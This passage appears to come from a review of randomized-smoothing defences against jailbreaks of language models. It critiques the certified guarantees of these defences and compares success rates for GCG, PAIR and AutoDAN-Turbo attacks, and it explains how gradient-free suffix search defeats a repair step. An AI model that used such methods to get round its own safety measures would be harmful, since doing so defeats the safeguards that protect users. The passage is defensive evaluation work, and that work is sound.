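| 50% | 65.8% | 15 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 |

The claimed radii are wrong. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complied whenever it saw that token would comply in most of them, so no proof that covers every possible model can guarantee a majority of refusals. The paper's theorem requires the leading decision to be ahead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance that all the changed tokens are hidden, but its proof gives 2(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.3, the required lead would be 140 percentage points, which is impossible. Even with only 10% of the tokens visible, the correct condition covers at most six changed tokens, not 28. The low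 attack success rates may still be accurate, but no valid certificate supports them. The paper does not describe an attack tailored to the whole voting system.

### Disrupting the prompt, then rewriting it

Lin and colleagues' disrupt-and-rectify defence edits and then repairs each copy of the prompt before the vote. If the vote allows the request, the model answers the original prompt.

In the better of its two versions, a small trained network chooses the repair step. This version kept most of the IFEval score on all four models:

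| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Disrupt-and-rectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 17.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.6% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |

It thus avoided 85% to 92% of SmoothLLM's loss. It also stopped more attacks. On Qwen, ready-made GCG suffixes succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 10.3% without the repair step.

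The guarantee depends on how often a single copy leads to a refusal. To link this rate to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defence edits. Ji and colleagues' results contradict this for SmoothLLM, whose refusal rate on GCG prompts was 86% when it changed 5% or 10% of the characters but only 24% when it changed 30%. In place of many of the lost refusals, the model replied that the prompt made no sense. If the judge counted such replies as compliance, as some judges did in the SmoothLLM tests, the system would answer the original jailbreak. With self-denoising, refusals rose from 92% to 100% over the same range, so the assumption is more plausible when a defence repairs the edited prompt.

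### How the defences fared against adaptive attacks

| Defence | Status of the guarantee | Results when the attack targeted the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Self-denoised smoothing | Proved for replaced words in classification | PAIR: 58–68% of requests refused, compared with 28% undefended |
| RESTA | None | PAIR succeeded on 2–36% of requests, AutoDAN-Turbo on 25–48% |
| CluCERT | Conditional, and the repair step breaks a premise of the proof | No jailbreak test |
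| Noise-augmented alignment | Stated theorem does not follow from its proof | None described |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | Conditional on each copy's refusal rate | PAIR succeeded on 2–22% of requests |

The RESTA figures come from the detection study by Lin and colleagues, and each range covers several models or noise levels. The studies used different models and judges, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the disrupt-and-rectify study, PAIR succeeded against SmoothLLM on 8% to 60% of requests, so the newer defence did better under the same conditions.

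Lin and colleagues used only PAIR for their adaptive test because their repair step blocks the gradients that GCG uses to improve a suffix. But an attacker can improve a suffix without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. In tests by Hase and colleagues, an attack of this kind succeeded on 44% of requests to Vicuna defended by RESTA, even though it had not been adapted to the defence.
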